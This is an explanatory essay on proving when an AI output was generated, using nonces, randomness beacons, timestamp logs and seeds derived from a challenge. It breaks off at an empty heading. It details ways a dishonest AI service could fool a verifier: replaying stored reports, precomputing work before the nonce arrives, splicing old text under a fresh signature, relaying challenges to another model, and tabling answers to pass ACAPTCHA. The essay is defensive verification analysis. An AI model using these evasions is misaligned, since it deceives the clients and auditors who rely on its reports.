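# Fresh challenges and nonces as evidence of when an AI output was generated

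## What a fresh challenge can show

A fresh challenge is an unpredictable value that one party sends to another to check whether the reply is new. Network designers have used such values since the 1970s to detect old messages that someone has recorded and sent again. The same method works on AI output. If a text depends on a value that nobody could have known before 9 a.m., the text could not have been finished before then.

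Suppose a client pays an AI service for a daily report on the finances of twelve suppliers. The reports have begun to look alike, and the client suspects that the service sends stored ones with the date changed. At 09:00:00 one morning, the client's computer generates a random 128-bit string and sends it with the request, along with a public rule that turns the string into a sequence for covering the suppliers. The service must print the string at the top of the report and cover the suppliers in that sequence. The report arrives at 09:00:40, and the client recomputes the sequence and checks whether the report follows it.

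In this exchange the client is the *verifier*, the party that issues the challenge and decides whether to accept the answer. The service is the *prover*, which returns an output with a claim about how or when it was produced. The *challenge* is the string together with the instruction for using it. The string alone is a *nonce*, a word that Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, explained as meaning "used only once". Single use is enough for some purposes, and Clark (1996), in *Attacking Authentication Protocols*, notes that a nonce need not be random so long as it is unique to the exchange. For dating an output, it must also be unpredictable to the prover. The client wants to establish *freshness*, which means that the output was produced after a given recent event, here the release of the string.

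### From an unpredictable value to a date

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, put the core inference in everyday terms. If you send Joe a number you have never used for this purpose, and Joe sends back something that depends on knowing it, then Joe's message is later than yours. For the supplier report, write *r* for the string and t₀ for the moment the client released it:

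1. Before t₀ the prover could not predict *r*.
2. The output depends on *r*.
3. Therefore somebody completed the output after t₀.

"Depends" has a testable meaning here, which is that this same report would almost certainly have failed the check if the client had drawn a different string. An output for which both premises hold has *temporal dependence*, meaning that nobody could have produced it before the challenge came out.

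Suppose the service had finished the report the night before. The report would list the twelve suppliers in one of 479,001,600 possible orders, and the order set by the string drawn the next morning would match it about once in 479 million draws. If the service had a million versions ready, each in a different order, one of them would match about once in 479 draws. The printed string is far harder to guess, with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but anyone can paste it onto the top of an old report in a second, so the order is the stronger evidence of when the report was generated.

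The result is evidence, not proof, and its strength depends on how well a live service follows instructions. If an honest service gets the order right 95 times in 100, it is about 455 times more likely to produce a match than a service with a million stored versions, and about 455 million times more likely than a service with a single stored report. A mismatch is much weaker evidence. The service with a single stored report is only about twenty times more likely to produce one than the honest service, because it nearly always fails to match and the honest service fails 5 times in 100.

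The word "completed" in the conclusion is deliberately weak, because the service might keep twelve old paragraphs on file, one for each supplier, and sort them when the string arrives. The sorted report would be fresh, since nobody could have put it in that order earlier, but every paragraph in it may be a year old. Burrows and colleagues have a rule that one fresh part makes the whole message fresh, but they assume that encryption binds the parts so that the recipient knows the sender sent them all at once. They treat two separately encrypted sections as two messages. Ordinary prose has no such binding, so a client who cares about the age of the paragraphs needs to make the paragraphs themselves depend on *r*.

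Attacks on the inference work by making one of its premises false. The simplest ones exploit a predictable challenge. If the client just numbers its requests, the service can answer Thursday's request on Monday, and the answer will depend on the right number even though it is three days old. A leaked random string also lets the service answer early. Because t₀ is the last moment at which the prover could not have known *r*, if the client's machine draws the string on Monday and a log file exposes it that evening, t₀ is Monday evening, whatever the time on the request. A client may draw the value itself or take it from a *randomness beacon*, a public service that publishes unpredictable values at stated times.

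In a *replay attack*, the prover presents an old, once valid answer as if it were new. Such an answer depends on an earlier string and not on *r*, so it passes only if the verifier fails to check or issues the same string twice. In a *precomputation attack*, the prover prepares all or most of the answer before the challenge arrives, which can violate either premise. With the twelve filed paragraphs, only a small part of the report depends on *r*. If a verifier always picks from the same hundred questions, the other premise fails, because a prover with a hundred stored answers has in effect predicted the challenge.

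### The earliest time and the latest time

A challenge establishes only the earliest time an output could have been completed. The service finished the supplier report no earlier than 09:00:00, but the challenge string doesn't show whether it finished then or a week later. The client gets the latest possible time from its own clock, which read 09:00:40 when the report arrived. The service therefore finished the report within that forty-second period.

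That satisfies the client, but an auditor who reads the same report next year has only the client's word for both times, and needs records that the client could not have made up afterwards. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain how to establish each bound in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. To show that a document was created after a given moment, the document must report events that nobody could have predicted before then. To show that it was created before a given moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. They describe a document with both kinds of evidence as "sandwiched" in time.

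The client can show that the report existed by a time t₁ by publishing its cryptographic hash at t₁. A cryptographic hash function compresses a document of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same value. Anyone who later sees the report can therefore recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. The contents stay private until then. Bayer and colleagues proposed publishing in newspaper advertisements, because libraries keep copies in many places and tampering with all of them is hard. Many documents can share one advertisement. The scheme combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single value remains. With a million documents, each owner has to keep only about twenty hash values to prove that their document was included. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp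 a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has run a service based on these ideas since 1995, publishing its current hash in the *New York Times*.

Even an accurate timestamp cannot replace the challenge, because it shows that a document existed by a certain date but not how long before then it was written. If the service publishes the hash of a report today, a reader cannot tell from the hash whether the report was written this morning or in 2023.

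Linking the stamps together does not show how old a document is either. In Haber and Stornetta's earlier scheme, the service chains each entry to the ones before it, so nobody can insert, replace or remove an entry unnoticed. The chain fixes only the order of the entries, and the newest entry may hold the hash of the oldest document.

Some definitions of timestamping require both bounds. Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues describe a timestamp as something from which anyone can verify that a document came neither before nor after the stated time, and they trace the idea back to the anagrams of Galileo and Newton. An anagram alone establishes only the latest possible date, because a scientist who published the scrambled letters of a discovery might have made it years earlier. To establish the earliest possible date as well, he would have had to include something unpredictable in the sentence before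 scrambling it. In the supplier report, *r* serves this purpose. The auditor also needs a public record of the release of *r*. Otherwise a client and a service acting together could pick a "random" string on Friday and claim that it dates from the following Monday.

### The protocols behind the practice

The method comes from the problem of setting up a private conversation over an open network. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could sit on every line and copy, alter or replay whatever passed. In their protocol for conventional encryption, where the same key locks and unlocks a message, computers A and B each share a secret key with a trusted server and have no key in common. The protocol gives them one in five messages:

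1. A sends the server its own name, B's name and a nonce.
2. The server invents a conversation key and sends it to A, encrypted under A's key, along with B's name, A's nonce and a packet for B. The packet holds the conversation key and A's name, encrypted under B's key.
3. A forwards the packet to B.
4. B opens it and sends A a nonce of its own, encrypted under the conversation key.
5. A subtracts one from B's nonce and sends the result back, encrypted in the same way.

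A's nonce serves the same purpose as the client's string. Without it, the intruder could replay an old reply from the server and get A to reuse an old key. But the packet B receives contains nothing that B knows to be new, so Needham and Schroeder added the last two messages.

The addition did not protect B against an old key. Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, asked what happens when an old conversation key leaks, and Clark writes out the resulting attack. The intruder has recorded the packet from an earlier run and has since obtained the key inside it. Posing as A, the intruder sends the packet to B, who replies with a new nonce encrypted under the old key. The intruder decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and answers. The answer is fresh because it depends on B's new nonce, but B has not tested the age of the key. When Burrows and colleagues analysed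 the protocol in their formal logic, they could complete the proof for B's side only by assuming that B takes the key to be fresh. They remark that the designers had not realised they were making this assumption.

Denning and Sacco repaired the protocol by putting a timestamp into the server's reply and into the packet, so that B can reject a packet with an old date. This let them drop the exchange of nonces between A and B. Needham and Schroeder had avoided timestamps for live connections because they require a reliable network-wide clock. Timestamps also leave a gap. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* (2002) records an attack, which it credits to Gavin Lowe, in which an intruder resends the same dated packet and B takes it for a new request. Needham and Schroeder's own repair, in *Authentication Revisited*, a note listed under the names of Schroeder, Gifford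 and Needham, kept to nonces. A first sends B a request, and B answers with a nonce encrypted under the key it shares with the server. A passes this to the server, which seals B's nonce into the packet with the conversation key, so that the key arrives tied to a value B knows to be new.

The client with the supplier report can easily make B's mistake. Each sends a random string and receives a reply that depends on it, but the part that matters (the key for B, the twelve paragraphs for the client) never depended on the string.

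### Recent, correct, from whom, with what effort

If the client has closed that hole and every paragraph depends on *r*, the client knows that the report is recent. A fresh answer by itself is not evidence that the figures are correct, that the model named in the contract wrote them, or that the model did the amount of work the client paid for.

Protocol designers have long distinguished such claims. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* separates the integrity of a message (nobody has altered it without authority) from the authentication of its source, and treats its timing separately from both. The logic of Burrows and colleagues has a different rule for each step. One rule uses a secret key to identify the source of a message, and another uses a nonce to show that the source has spoken recently. A third rule concludes that the statement is true, but it applies only where the reader already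 trusts the source as an authority on the subject. A nonce doesn't help with that third step, because a report that a model wrote forty seconds ago can get a supplier's debts wrong just as an old one can.

Their nonce rule also lets us conclude that the sender of a recent statement believes it, because the logic assumes that participants are honest. A client who suspects its AI service cannot make that assumption. The client can still draw conclusions about timing, since a dishonest prover has no better way of knowing *r* in advance than an honest one.

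A fresh reply can mislead about who answered, as an example from Clark shows. A and B share a key. To check that B is running, A encrypts a number, sends it, and expects the number plus one in return, encrypted under the same key. An intruder intercepts the message and sends it back to A, as if B were starting its own check. A follows the rules, adds one, encrypts the result and sends it. The intruder returns this to A as the answer to A's original challenge. The reply is seconds old and passes all of A's tests, but it came from A itself, and Clark observes that B "may no longer exist".

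An AI service can do the same thing more easily with a *relay attack*, in which it passes the challenge to another party or machine, perhaps a cheaper model, and returns that answer as its own. The string reaches the actual writer, the report depends on it, and both premises of the timing inference hold. To learn which system answered, the verifier needs something that only that system can do, such as signing with a key that it alone holds. *Remote attestation*, a procedure by which a machine gives a distant verifier signed evidence of its own state, adds this to the nonce.

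The bracket sets only an upper limit on how long the service worked with *r*. Any work that depended on *r* fell between 09:00:00 and 09:00:40, so a service that claims to have spent an hour on the client's string is wrong. A claim of thirty seconds' hard computation is consistent with the two times, but they don't support it, because the service could have written the report in two seconds and then waited to send it.

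## Where the unpredictable value comes from

The dating argument works only if the service could not predict *r*. That depends on how the client generates *r* and on what the service knows about the method.

### How much unpredictability a challenge needs

Cryptographers measure unpredictability as *min-entropy*. If the prover's best single guess at the coming value, using everything it knows, is right with probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. A uniformly random string of *k* bits has *k* bits of min-entropy, because any guess is right with probability 1/2ᵏ.

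Min-entropy is based on the best guess rather than the average one, which matters when a generator is faulty. If a 128-bit generator returns all zeros half the time and a random string the other half, its ordinary entropy, which is an average, is about 65 bits. Its min-entropy is only one bit, and a prover that prepares an answer to the all-zeros string in advance will pass half the time. A long string can also be easy to guess. If the client's software computes its 128-bit string from the time of day in whole seconds, a service that knows this has only 86,400 candidates, or about 16 bits, and 60 candidates if it also knows the minute of the request.

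If the prover has prepared answers for *N* values of a uniform *k*-bit nonce, a new nonce matches one of them with probability *N*/2ᵏ. With a million answers and a 32-bit nonce, the probability is about one in 4,300. With a trillion answers and a 128-bit nonce, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

Nonces can also repeat by accident, which gives a prover the chance to replay an old answer. Over *q* sessions with *k*-bit nonces, the probability that some nonce repeats is about 1 − exp(−*q*²/2ᵏ⁺¹). The formula contains *q*² because *q* sessions form about *q*²/2 pairs, any of which might match. For 100,000 sessions, the probability is about 69% with 32-bit nonces and about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁹ with 128-bit nonces. The 69% is the chance of a repeat anywhere in the series. With 32-bit nonces, a service that has kept all 100,000 answers has only about a one in 43,000 chance of reusing one in the next session.

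A counter never repeats, but anyone who has seen the last number can predict the next one, so for them its min-entropy is zero. A clock reading in milliseconds is not much better. If the service knows the request will come between 09:00 and 09:01, it can prepare 60,000 answers in advance, one for each possible reading.

### A private string or a public one

A client that draws *r* on its own machine and shows it to nobody has good reason to think the service could not predict it. The auditor who reads the report next year does not have that assurance, because the client may have given the service the string a week early or may not have drawn it at random. A client and a service acting together could take an old report and try strings until the public rule produced the order of suppliers already in it. This would take about 479 million attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make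 in minutes.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes spot checks on a language model's computation, requires authenticated evidence of the nonce exchange if a third party is to verify the result later. This evidence can establish when the client sent the nonce, but not when the service first obtained it.

With a randomness beacon, neither party chooses the value. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) requires each round of a beacon to have only one possible output, which nobody can predict before a scheduled time and anyone can verify afterwards. Outsiders can check that a published value is authentic, but they can't tell from the value itself whether someone knew it early.

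### One operator: the NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes a "pulse" every minute. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) specifies the format. Each pulse contains 512 fresh random bits, a timestamp, a digital signature and the previous pulse's output. Its own output is a hash of all its other fields. Because of this chaining, changing an old pulse means changing every later one. Pulses also include some older outputs as shortcuts, so an auditor can check the link between two pulses fifty years apart by examining fewer than 200 pulses.

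The operator has to keep several promises, including not to release a pulse before its timestamp and not to generate the randomness too far ahead. Kelsey and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot in general verify that the operator keeps these promises, and they describe how a compromised beacon might break them. Its software could encrypt a counter under a secret key and publish the results as its random values. They would look random to everyone else, but an accomplice with the key could compute them in advance. Even if the software works correctly, an attacker could make the clock run fast, so that the beacon generates a day's pulses in an hour. A compromised database could then pass them to an accomplice while withholding them from the public until the scheduled times.

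One defence is to give the beacon its own challenge, an unpredictable value from outside such as another beacon's output. The pulse format has a field for this value, and NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* explains that such values can prove that some pulses were not computed before a certain time. Operators don't have to fill the field in every pulse, and it contains only zeros in a sample pulse from December 2018.

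Another defence is to combine two beacons. Each pulse includes a hash of a random value that the beacon will reveal in its next pulse. A user collects both beacons' 12:00 pulses, waits for the 12:01 pulses, checks the revealed values against the earlier hashes, and hashes everything together. Neither operator can change its contribution after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable if at least one is honest.

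An operator could also sign two different pulses for the same minute and show one to the client and the other to the auditor. Anyone who obtains both has proof of misconduct, but someone who sees only one may notice nothing. In a draft that NIST was still developing in January 2025, Kelsey and colleagues suggest that outside archives keep copies of pulses, such as the first of each day.

### Many operators: drand

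drand is a beacon that a group called the League of Entropy runs on many machines, so that no single member can compute a value alone. Each machine holds a share of a signing key. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* describes a round: the machines sign the same message with their shares, and once enough partial signatures are available, anyone can combine them into one full signature. A hash of that signature is the random value. drand (2023) announced a faster network called quicknet, launched that August, which produces a value every three seconds. In quicknet anyone can work out the message for a future round, but not the signature on it.

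Each drand round has only one valid signature, so drand cannot give the client and the auditor different values, and no member can steer the result. But the same property lets anyone with enough shares compute every future round. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls the required number of machines, always more than half, can predict the values but cannot bias them.

That distinction does little to help date an output, though it may reassure someone who runs a lottery. A prover working with such an attacker could write next year's reports today, and the published values would be the same as if nobody had cheated. drand recommends periodically giving the machines new shares, which makes stolen shares useless unless the attacker has already collected enough of them.

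Smaller leaks are possible with fewer corrupted machines. An eavesdropper on unencrypted traffic could assemble a value before the honest machines do, by at most half the round-trip time of the slowest link. An attacker who disables about half the machines and controls the last share needed can complete the value alone and decide when to release it. drand tells users to rely on the round number, not the exact time, so a verifier with a tight deadline should allow a margin and be suspicious of late rounds.

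### No operator: Bitcoin blocks

Bitcoin can supply an unpredictable value without an operator to trust. Computers called miners add a block of transactions to its shared ledger, the blockchain, about every ten minutes. To add a block, a miner varies the block's contents until its hash falls below a target, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Nobody can predict the resulting hash. Pierrot and Wesolowski, in *Malleability of the blockchain's entropy*, work with a min-entropy of about 68 bits per block, from which a verifier can extract about 34 nearly uniform bits.

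Miners can influence the value by discarding blocks they find. Suppose a verifier takes a single bit from the next block and an attacker wants it to be 1. Whenever the attacker finds a block that gives 0, it discards the block, forgoes the reward and keeps mining. Let *μ* be the probability that a random block gives a result the attacker wants, and *α* the attacker's share of all mining power. With probability *α*(1 − *μ*), the attacker finds the next block but doesn't want its result, so it discards the block and tries again. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability *μ*/(1 − *α*(1 − *μ*)).

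With a quarter of the mining power, the attacker can raise the chance of a 1 from 50% to about 57%. The expected cost is a seventh of a block reward, which was about $7,600 when Pierrot and Wesolowski wrote. By also mining in secret to replace unwelcome blocks that others publish, the attacker can raise the chance to about 60% for around $53,000. A day's head start raises the chance to 74%.

Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder (2015) judged the method secure enough to use. They assumed an attacker who could bribe every miner, and Pierrot and Wesolowski report their estimate of the cost of forcing one bit as 50 bitcoins. The formula in Pierrot and Wesolowski's own paper puts the cost of the same attack at one lost block reward, which was 25 bitcoins in 2015. On either estimate, a single bit from a block is unsuitable for deciding anything worth much more than the attack would cost.

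Bias in the random value is a minor problem for dating an output, and early knowledge of the value matters more. An attacker who can choose among *m* random candidates reduces the min-entropy by at most log₂ *m* bits, so a thousand candidates remove only about ten bits. A miner who finds a block, however, knows its hash before anyone else and can withhold the block. If that miner has a quarter of the mining power, the rest of the network needs about thirteen minutes on average to find a rival block. A prover who mines, or who pays a miner, can use that time to write the answer.

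Two miners sometimes find blocks at nearly the same moment, and for a while different people see different values for the same position in the chain. Pierrot and Wesolowski count 540 such forks after block 142,257, nearly all of them one block long and none longer than four. They consider six further blocks enough to settle a value, which takes about an hour. But if the client waits that long before sending the challenge, the service has had the value for an hour too. It is better to use the newest block at once and check later that it stayed in the chain.

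### Who picks the round

Even a sound beacon can produce a worthless challenge if the prover chooses which round to use. An answer tied to last month's value only shows that someone completed it after that value came out. The prover can also search old rounds for one that suits it. Quicknet produces 28,800 values a day, so a service with a million stored versions of the supplier report can expect about sixty matches if it can pick any round from the past day. With a single round, its chance of a match is one in 479. *Seal, Then Sample* rules out this choice of round for the same reason.

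The client can remove it by requiring the first quicknet value scheduled after the request. Kelsey and colleagues advise users to announce in advance which beacon and which pulse they will use, and what they will do if that pulse never appears. For users who cannot announce a plan, they recommend noon UTC, preferably on the first of the month, so that nobody can try many times of day and pick the most convenient one.

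A client that does not fully trust a beacon can hash its own secret string together with the beacon's value. The service then cannot predict the challenge without knowing both the string and the value. To convince an auditor as well, the client must publish a hash of its string before the beacon releases its value. Otherwise, the client could search for a string that fits an old report.

### Julian Assange and block 447506

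In January 2017 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, used the hash of a Bitcoin block to show that a video was live. Some of his supporters had speculated for months that he was dead. CoinDesk's *Julian Assange Just Read Out a Bitcoin Block Hash* (2017) reported that he read out the hash of the latest block, number 447506, during a livestream on 10 January in which he answered questions from Reddit users. He chose a block hash because it is hard to produce.

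In a transcript printed by IBTimes UK, Assange suggested giving the block number and at least eight digits of the hash. Eight hexadecimal digits amount to 32 bits, so someone with one recording made in advance would match them by luck about once in 4.3 billion attempts. He read out 26 digits. He first gave the block number as 445706, then corrected it to 447506 and joked that the mistake showed the video was live. Block 445706 is 1,800 blocks earlier, or about twelve and a half days at ten minutes a block. The hash dates the reading, because the block number is only a counter and anyone could have named 447506 weeks before.

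The reading shows that someone completed that part of the video after a miner found the block. It doesn't by itself date the rest of the video, though continuous footage makes it harder to splice a fresh reading into an old interview. Constellation Research's *Julian Assange quoting blockchain hash does not prove he's alive* (2017) objected that the blockchain alone could not prove his existence. Viewers also had to recognise the man on screen and believe that nobody could have faked him in the time available.

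Private Internet Access' *He's Alive* raised the possibility that someone had synthesised Assange's face and voice. Viewers' belief that he was speaking depended on a forger having too little time to fake the video after the hash appeared. Software that imitates a person live removes that time limit, because it can speak a new hash as soon as an operator types it in. The hash still shows that the video is recent, since a forger would also have had to wait for it, but viewers can no longer conclude that a human being, let alone Assange, spoke the words.

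### How a third party gets the latest time

People who watched the stream could tell from their own clocks when Assange had finished reading. Someone who finds the video today can't, but CoinDesk's report from the same day shows that the reading had happened by then. Most AI outputs get no press coverage, so an auditor needs some other record of when they were produced.

The simplest record is a trusted timestamp, in which an authority signs the hash of the document together with the time. The auditor has to trust the authority's clock and honesty. Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to make false dates infeasible even if the service colluded with the user, and their chained log stops it from backdating an entry.

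They also proposed a scheme that uses other users as witnesses, which Bayer and colleagues summarise. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator, which picks several users to date and sign the hash. The owner cannot choose friendly witnesses, because the document determines who they are. The signatures form a certificate that the auditor can check without relying on anyone to have kept records. Publishing a combined hash for many documents spreads the evidence more widely, but does not guarantee that enough people keep it.

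An append-only log lets its operator add entries but not quietly remove them. It still needs outside copies, because otherwise the operator could show one history to the client and another to the auditor, as a dishonest beacon operator could. A hash function or signature key that is safe now may also not be safe in twenty years. Bayer and colleagues recommend timestamping the document and its old certificate together under a newer method before the old method fails. Haber and Stornetta had suggested renewing only the certificate, but that does not work if someone learns to produce two documents with the same hash, because the old certificate would then fit both.

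For the supplier report, the client can take the quicknet value scheduled for 09:00:00 and submit the hash of the finished report to a public log at 09:00:40. If the log publishes its entries every minute, an auditor can tell when the report was finished to within about a minute or two, without relying on the client's clock. If the log publishes only in the next morning's newspaper, the range is nearly a full day.

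## Tying the output to the challenge

Suppose the service wrote the supplier report last week. When the client's string arrives on Monday morning, the service appends it to the old file, signs the result and sends it within a second. This dates only the signing, but the client may take the whole document to be new because the signature is new and covers every word.

This is a precomputation attack. The work a prover does before it learns *r* is the *offline* part, and the work it does afterwards is the *online* part. An honest service may do nearly all its work online, but a challenge gives evidence only about work that no prover could have done offline, which for the signed file is one signature.

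The client therefore has to make the work it cares about depend on *r*. Roughly from weakest to strongest, it can have the service repeat *r*, sign *r* together with the report, read *r* in the prompt, take its task from *r*, or use *r* to choose its words.

### Echoes and signatures

Repeating *r* takes only a copy and paste. Signing a hash of the report and *r* shows that somebody with the key handled both together after t₀, and nobody can later swap in a different report without breaking the signature. But the service can still write the whole report in advance, and even do most of the hashing. Common hash functions such as SHA-256 read a file in blocks from start to finish, so if *r* comes last, the service needs to process only the end of the file once *r* arrives. Putting *r* first forces the service to hash the whole report after *r* arrives, but that takes well under a millisecond.

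Signatures do not expose spliced text either. The service could have a model write a new opening paragraph that discusses *r*, then attach ten old pages. The signature would cover both, and a reader could not tell from it where the new text ends and the old text begins.

### A nonce in the prompt

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If the client puts *r* in the prompt, *r* can influence every token of the report. The position of *r* in the prompt determines how much of the prompt the service then has to process online.

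Most language models use *causal attention*, which means that the internal state for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a prompt contains 10,000 tokens of accounts and instructions, plus a 30-token nonce. If the nonce comes at the end, the service can compute the states for the first 10,000 tokens the night before, because they don't depend on *r*, and leave only the nonce and the report for the morning. If the nonce comes at the start, all 10,000 states depend on it, so the service has to process the entire prompt after t₀.

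AI companies openly do this kind of preparation, which they call prompt caching. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) describes how a provider keeps the states from an earlier request, checks whether a new prompt begins with the same text, and computes states only for the tokens after the shared part. Fahey's test prompts were 4,096 tokens long and shared their first 3,891 tokens, so a provider that had cached one of them needed to process only 205 tokens of the next. To measure the time without caching, Fahey sent a new random prompt, which in effect begins with a nonce.

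Fahey cites early measurements in which caching made models 1.5 to 10 times faster on GPUs and 20 to 70 times faster on CPUs. OpenAI passed some of the saving on to customers by discounting cached input for its GPT-5 models by 90%. At that discount, a client that sends the same 10,000 tokens of accounts every day pays nearly ten times as much for input if it moves the nonce from the end of the prompt to the start.

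A client that agrees to caching has no reason to treat it as cheating, but should know that the service does part of the work before the request arrives. Some providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. If the count is accurate, the client can see how much of the prompt the service had already processed, but a dishonest service could report any number.

Neither position helps if the answer doesn't depend on the nonce. Suppose the client asks how much supplier seven owes. If the nonce is at the start, an honest service processes all 10,000 tokens again and returns the same figure as yesterday. A dishonest service can skip the model and send yesterday's figure, and the client can't tell the difference.

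A verifier with its own copy of the model could ask for evidence of the internal computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which the provider compresses the model's internal states into short fingerprints, and the verifier recomputes them. If the nonce is at the start of the prompt, the fingerprints depend on *r*. But the provider can place last week's report after the new prompt and run the model over both, which yields valid fingerprints for text the model did not write that day. Karvonen and colleagues say such fingerprints prove "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity".

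Running the model over a finished text also takes less computing time than generating one, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. By one estimate, the difference is three to five times in many cases. Valid fingerprints therefore show that somebody ran the model over the report after t₀, but the report itself may be a week old.

### Tasks derived from the nonce

With a derived task, *r* determines what the service must do, as in the client's rule for ordering the suppliers. The client can check the result without access to the model. A prover can try to counter this by preparing answers to many possible tasks in advance.

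Suppose a table of stored answers covers a fraction *f* of the challenges, weighted by how often the client draws them. If the client draws *n* challenges independently, the table contains all the answers with probability *f*ⁿ. With 90% coverage, it takes 44 rounds to bring this probability below 1%. With 50% coverage it takes seven rounds, and with 99% coverage it takes 459.

An honest service also makes mistakes. One that answers 95% of challenges correctly gets all 44 right only about 10% of the time, so a client that demands a perfect score will usually reject it. The client has to allow some errors and add rounds to compensate.

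If a service passes 44 rounds, the client can conclude that it did some of the work after t₀, but not that it did all of it. A prover with 90% coverage can look up most of the answers and use a live model for the rest. It will pass about as often as an honest service, even though on average only four or five of its 44 answers will be new.

The prover may also need far fewer stored answers than there are possible challenges, as with the twelve filed paragraphs. Suppose the client uses *r* to select five of 1,000 invoices for the report to explain. There are about 8.25 trillion possible selections, but a service with 1,000 stored explanations can answer every one. The client could instead ask a question that depends on all five invoices together and that separate explanations would not answer, such as which invoice best accounts for the differences between the other four.

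*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this mistake in a test that websites could use to admit AI agents while keeping out humans and simple scripts. In each of three rounds, the agent reads a dense technical narrative and must answer a question about it with a short string within a time limit. There are *D* subject areas, each with *N* sets of three narratives, one for each round. Each narrative has *q* questions, from which the server draws one. This gives *D* × *N* × *q*³ possible sessions, and the paper claims that this variety makes replay and precomputation infeasible.

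A script can answer the three parts separately, because under the paper's algorithm the correct answer in each round depends only on the narrative set, the part and the question drawn for that part. The second narrative refers back to the first, so an agent that reads it has to remember what came before, but a script can look up the text of the question in a table and return the stored answer. For *D* subjects, *N* sets per subject and *q* questions per part, the table needs 3 × *D* × *N* × *q* answers. The prototype has five subjects, four sets per subject and three questions per part, so 180 answers cover all 540 possible sessions. With ten questions per part, the same 20 sets would give 20,000 possible sessions, and 600 answers would cover them.

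An attacker could build the table by sending a capable agent through the test and recording the answers the server accepts. Each part has 60 possible questions across the 20 sets, and each completed session reveals one of them. If all questions are equally likely, about 140 completed sessions would reveal roughly 90% of each part's questions. A script that cannot read could then pass about 73% of later sessions.

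Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is finite, and they advise operators to retire a set once outsiders have seen it. Making each answer depend on the earlier draws would help only a little, since the prototype's table would grow from 180 answers to 780. It would be better to put new figures into the narratives for every session and ask for results calculated from them. Xu and colleagues also describe a version in which agents test each other and the verifier writes a new challenge each time. The prover then has no stored answer to look up, provided it cannot predict what the verifier will write.

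Test questions written after a model is frozen use the same logic. Once a developer has finished training a model, its weights (the numbers that training sets) cannot contain the answers to questions that nobody has written yet. Xu and colleagues, for example, had Claude Opus 4.6 write their narratives and then tested an agent running on the same model. The model wrote the narratives after it was trained, so it could not have memorised them in training. This does not rule out a stored table, and a model may also find its own questions easier than someone else's.

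### Randomness derived from the nonce

The client can also have *r* determine the random numbers used to pick the model's words. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, and a sampling program uses these scores and random numbers to choose one. The random numbers are generated from a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the service has to compute the seed from *r*, it cannot know which tokens the sampler will choose until *r* arrives.

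Many services use the Gumbel-max rule, which works as follows:

1. The model gives each token *i* a score ℓᵢ.
2. The program uses the seed to generate a random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token, and converts it to noise *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ).
3. It chooses the token with the largest value of ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ, where *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the noise matters.

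The noise is distributed so that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. For example, suppose the model gives "rose" a probability of 60% and "fell" 40%, so that at temperature 1 their scores are −0.51 and −0.92. If the seed gives them noise of 0.2 and 1.1, the totals are −0.31 and 0.18, so "fell" is chosen. Another seed might give noise of 0.9 and 0.3, making the totals 0.39 and −0.62, so "rose" is chosen. Over many seeds, "rose" is chosen 60% of the time.

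To check a report, the verifier runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the finished text, regenerates the noise from *r*, and checks whether each token in the report was the winner. The verifier must also know which sampling rule the service used, because the same seed can produce different text under different rules. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes another common rule, which draws a single random number and picks the token at that point in the cumulative probabilities.

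#### The entropy limit

Suppose a prover wrote a text *y* before it knew *r*. The text passes an exact check only if the new noise selects every token in it. The probability of that is *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability that the model would write *y* in response to the prompt *x*. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence that the service generated the text after *r* came out if the text is unlikely, but weak evidence if it is predictable.

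The average of −log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*) over everything the model might write is the *entropy* of the output given the prompt. It limits how much information about *r* the text can carry. Rinberg and colleagues use the same limit to work out how much stolen data a compromised server could hide in ordinary replies.

If a report has 200 tokens and each is an even choice between two words, its entropy is 200 bits, and an old report passes with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. At temperature 0, the rule multiplies the noise by zero and always picks the highest score. The entropy is then zero, every seed gives the same report, and a stored copy passes every time. Karvonen and colleagues recommend temperature 0 for quick checks on whether a service runs the right model, because the two sides don't have to agree on a seed. Such a check can't show when the output was generated, because the output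 doesn't depend on the seed.

Real text falls between these cases. Karvonen and colleagues measured the average entropy of three open models at temperature 1, with the least likely tokens excluded. Their results come to about 0.4 to 0.7 bits per token, or 78 to 147 bits for 200 tokens, assuming they used natural logarithms. Entropy varies widely between kinds of text, and they note that a list of consecutive numbers has much lower entropy than a list of random ones. In the supplier report, the model has some freedom in how it describes a debt but almost none in copying the amount from the accounts. The seed therefore provides little evidence of when the figures were generated, and the client may care about the figures most.

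A dishonest prover can also do better than the average by storing the most likely text. Suppose each of the 200 tokens has two options, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. The entropy is about 94 bits, but a text made up entirely of the more likely options passes with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion, which is equivalent to only about 30 bits. The client should therefore use min-entropy here, as it does when choosing the nonce.

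#### Checking despite numerical noise

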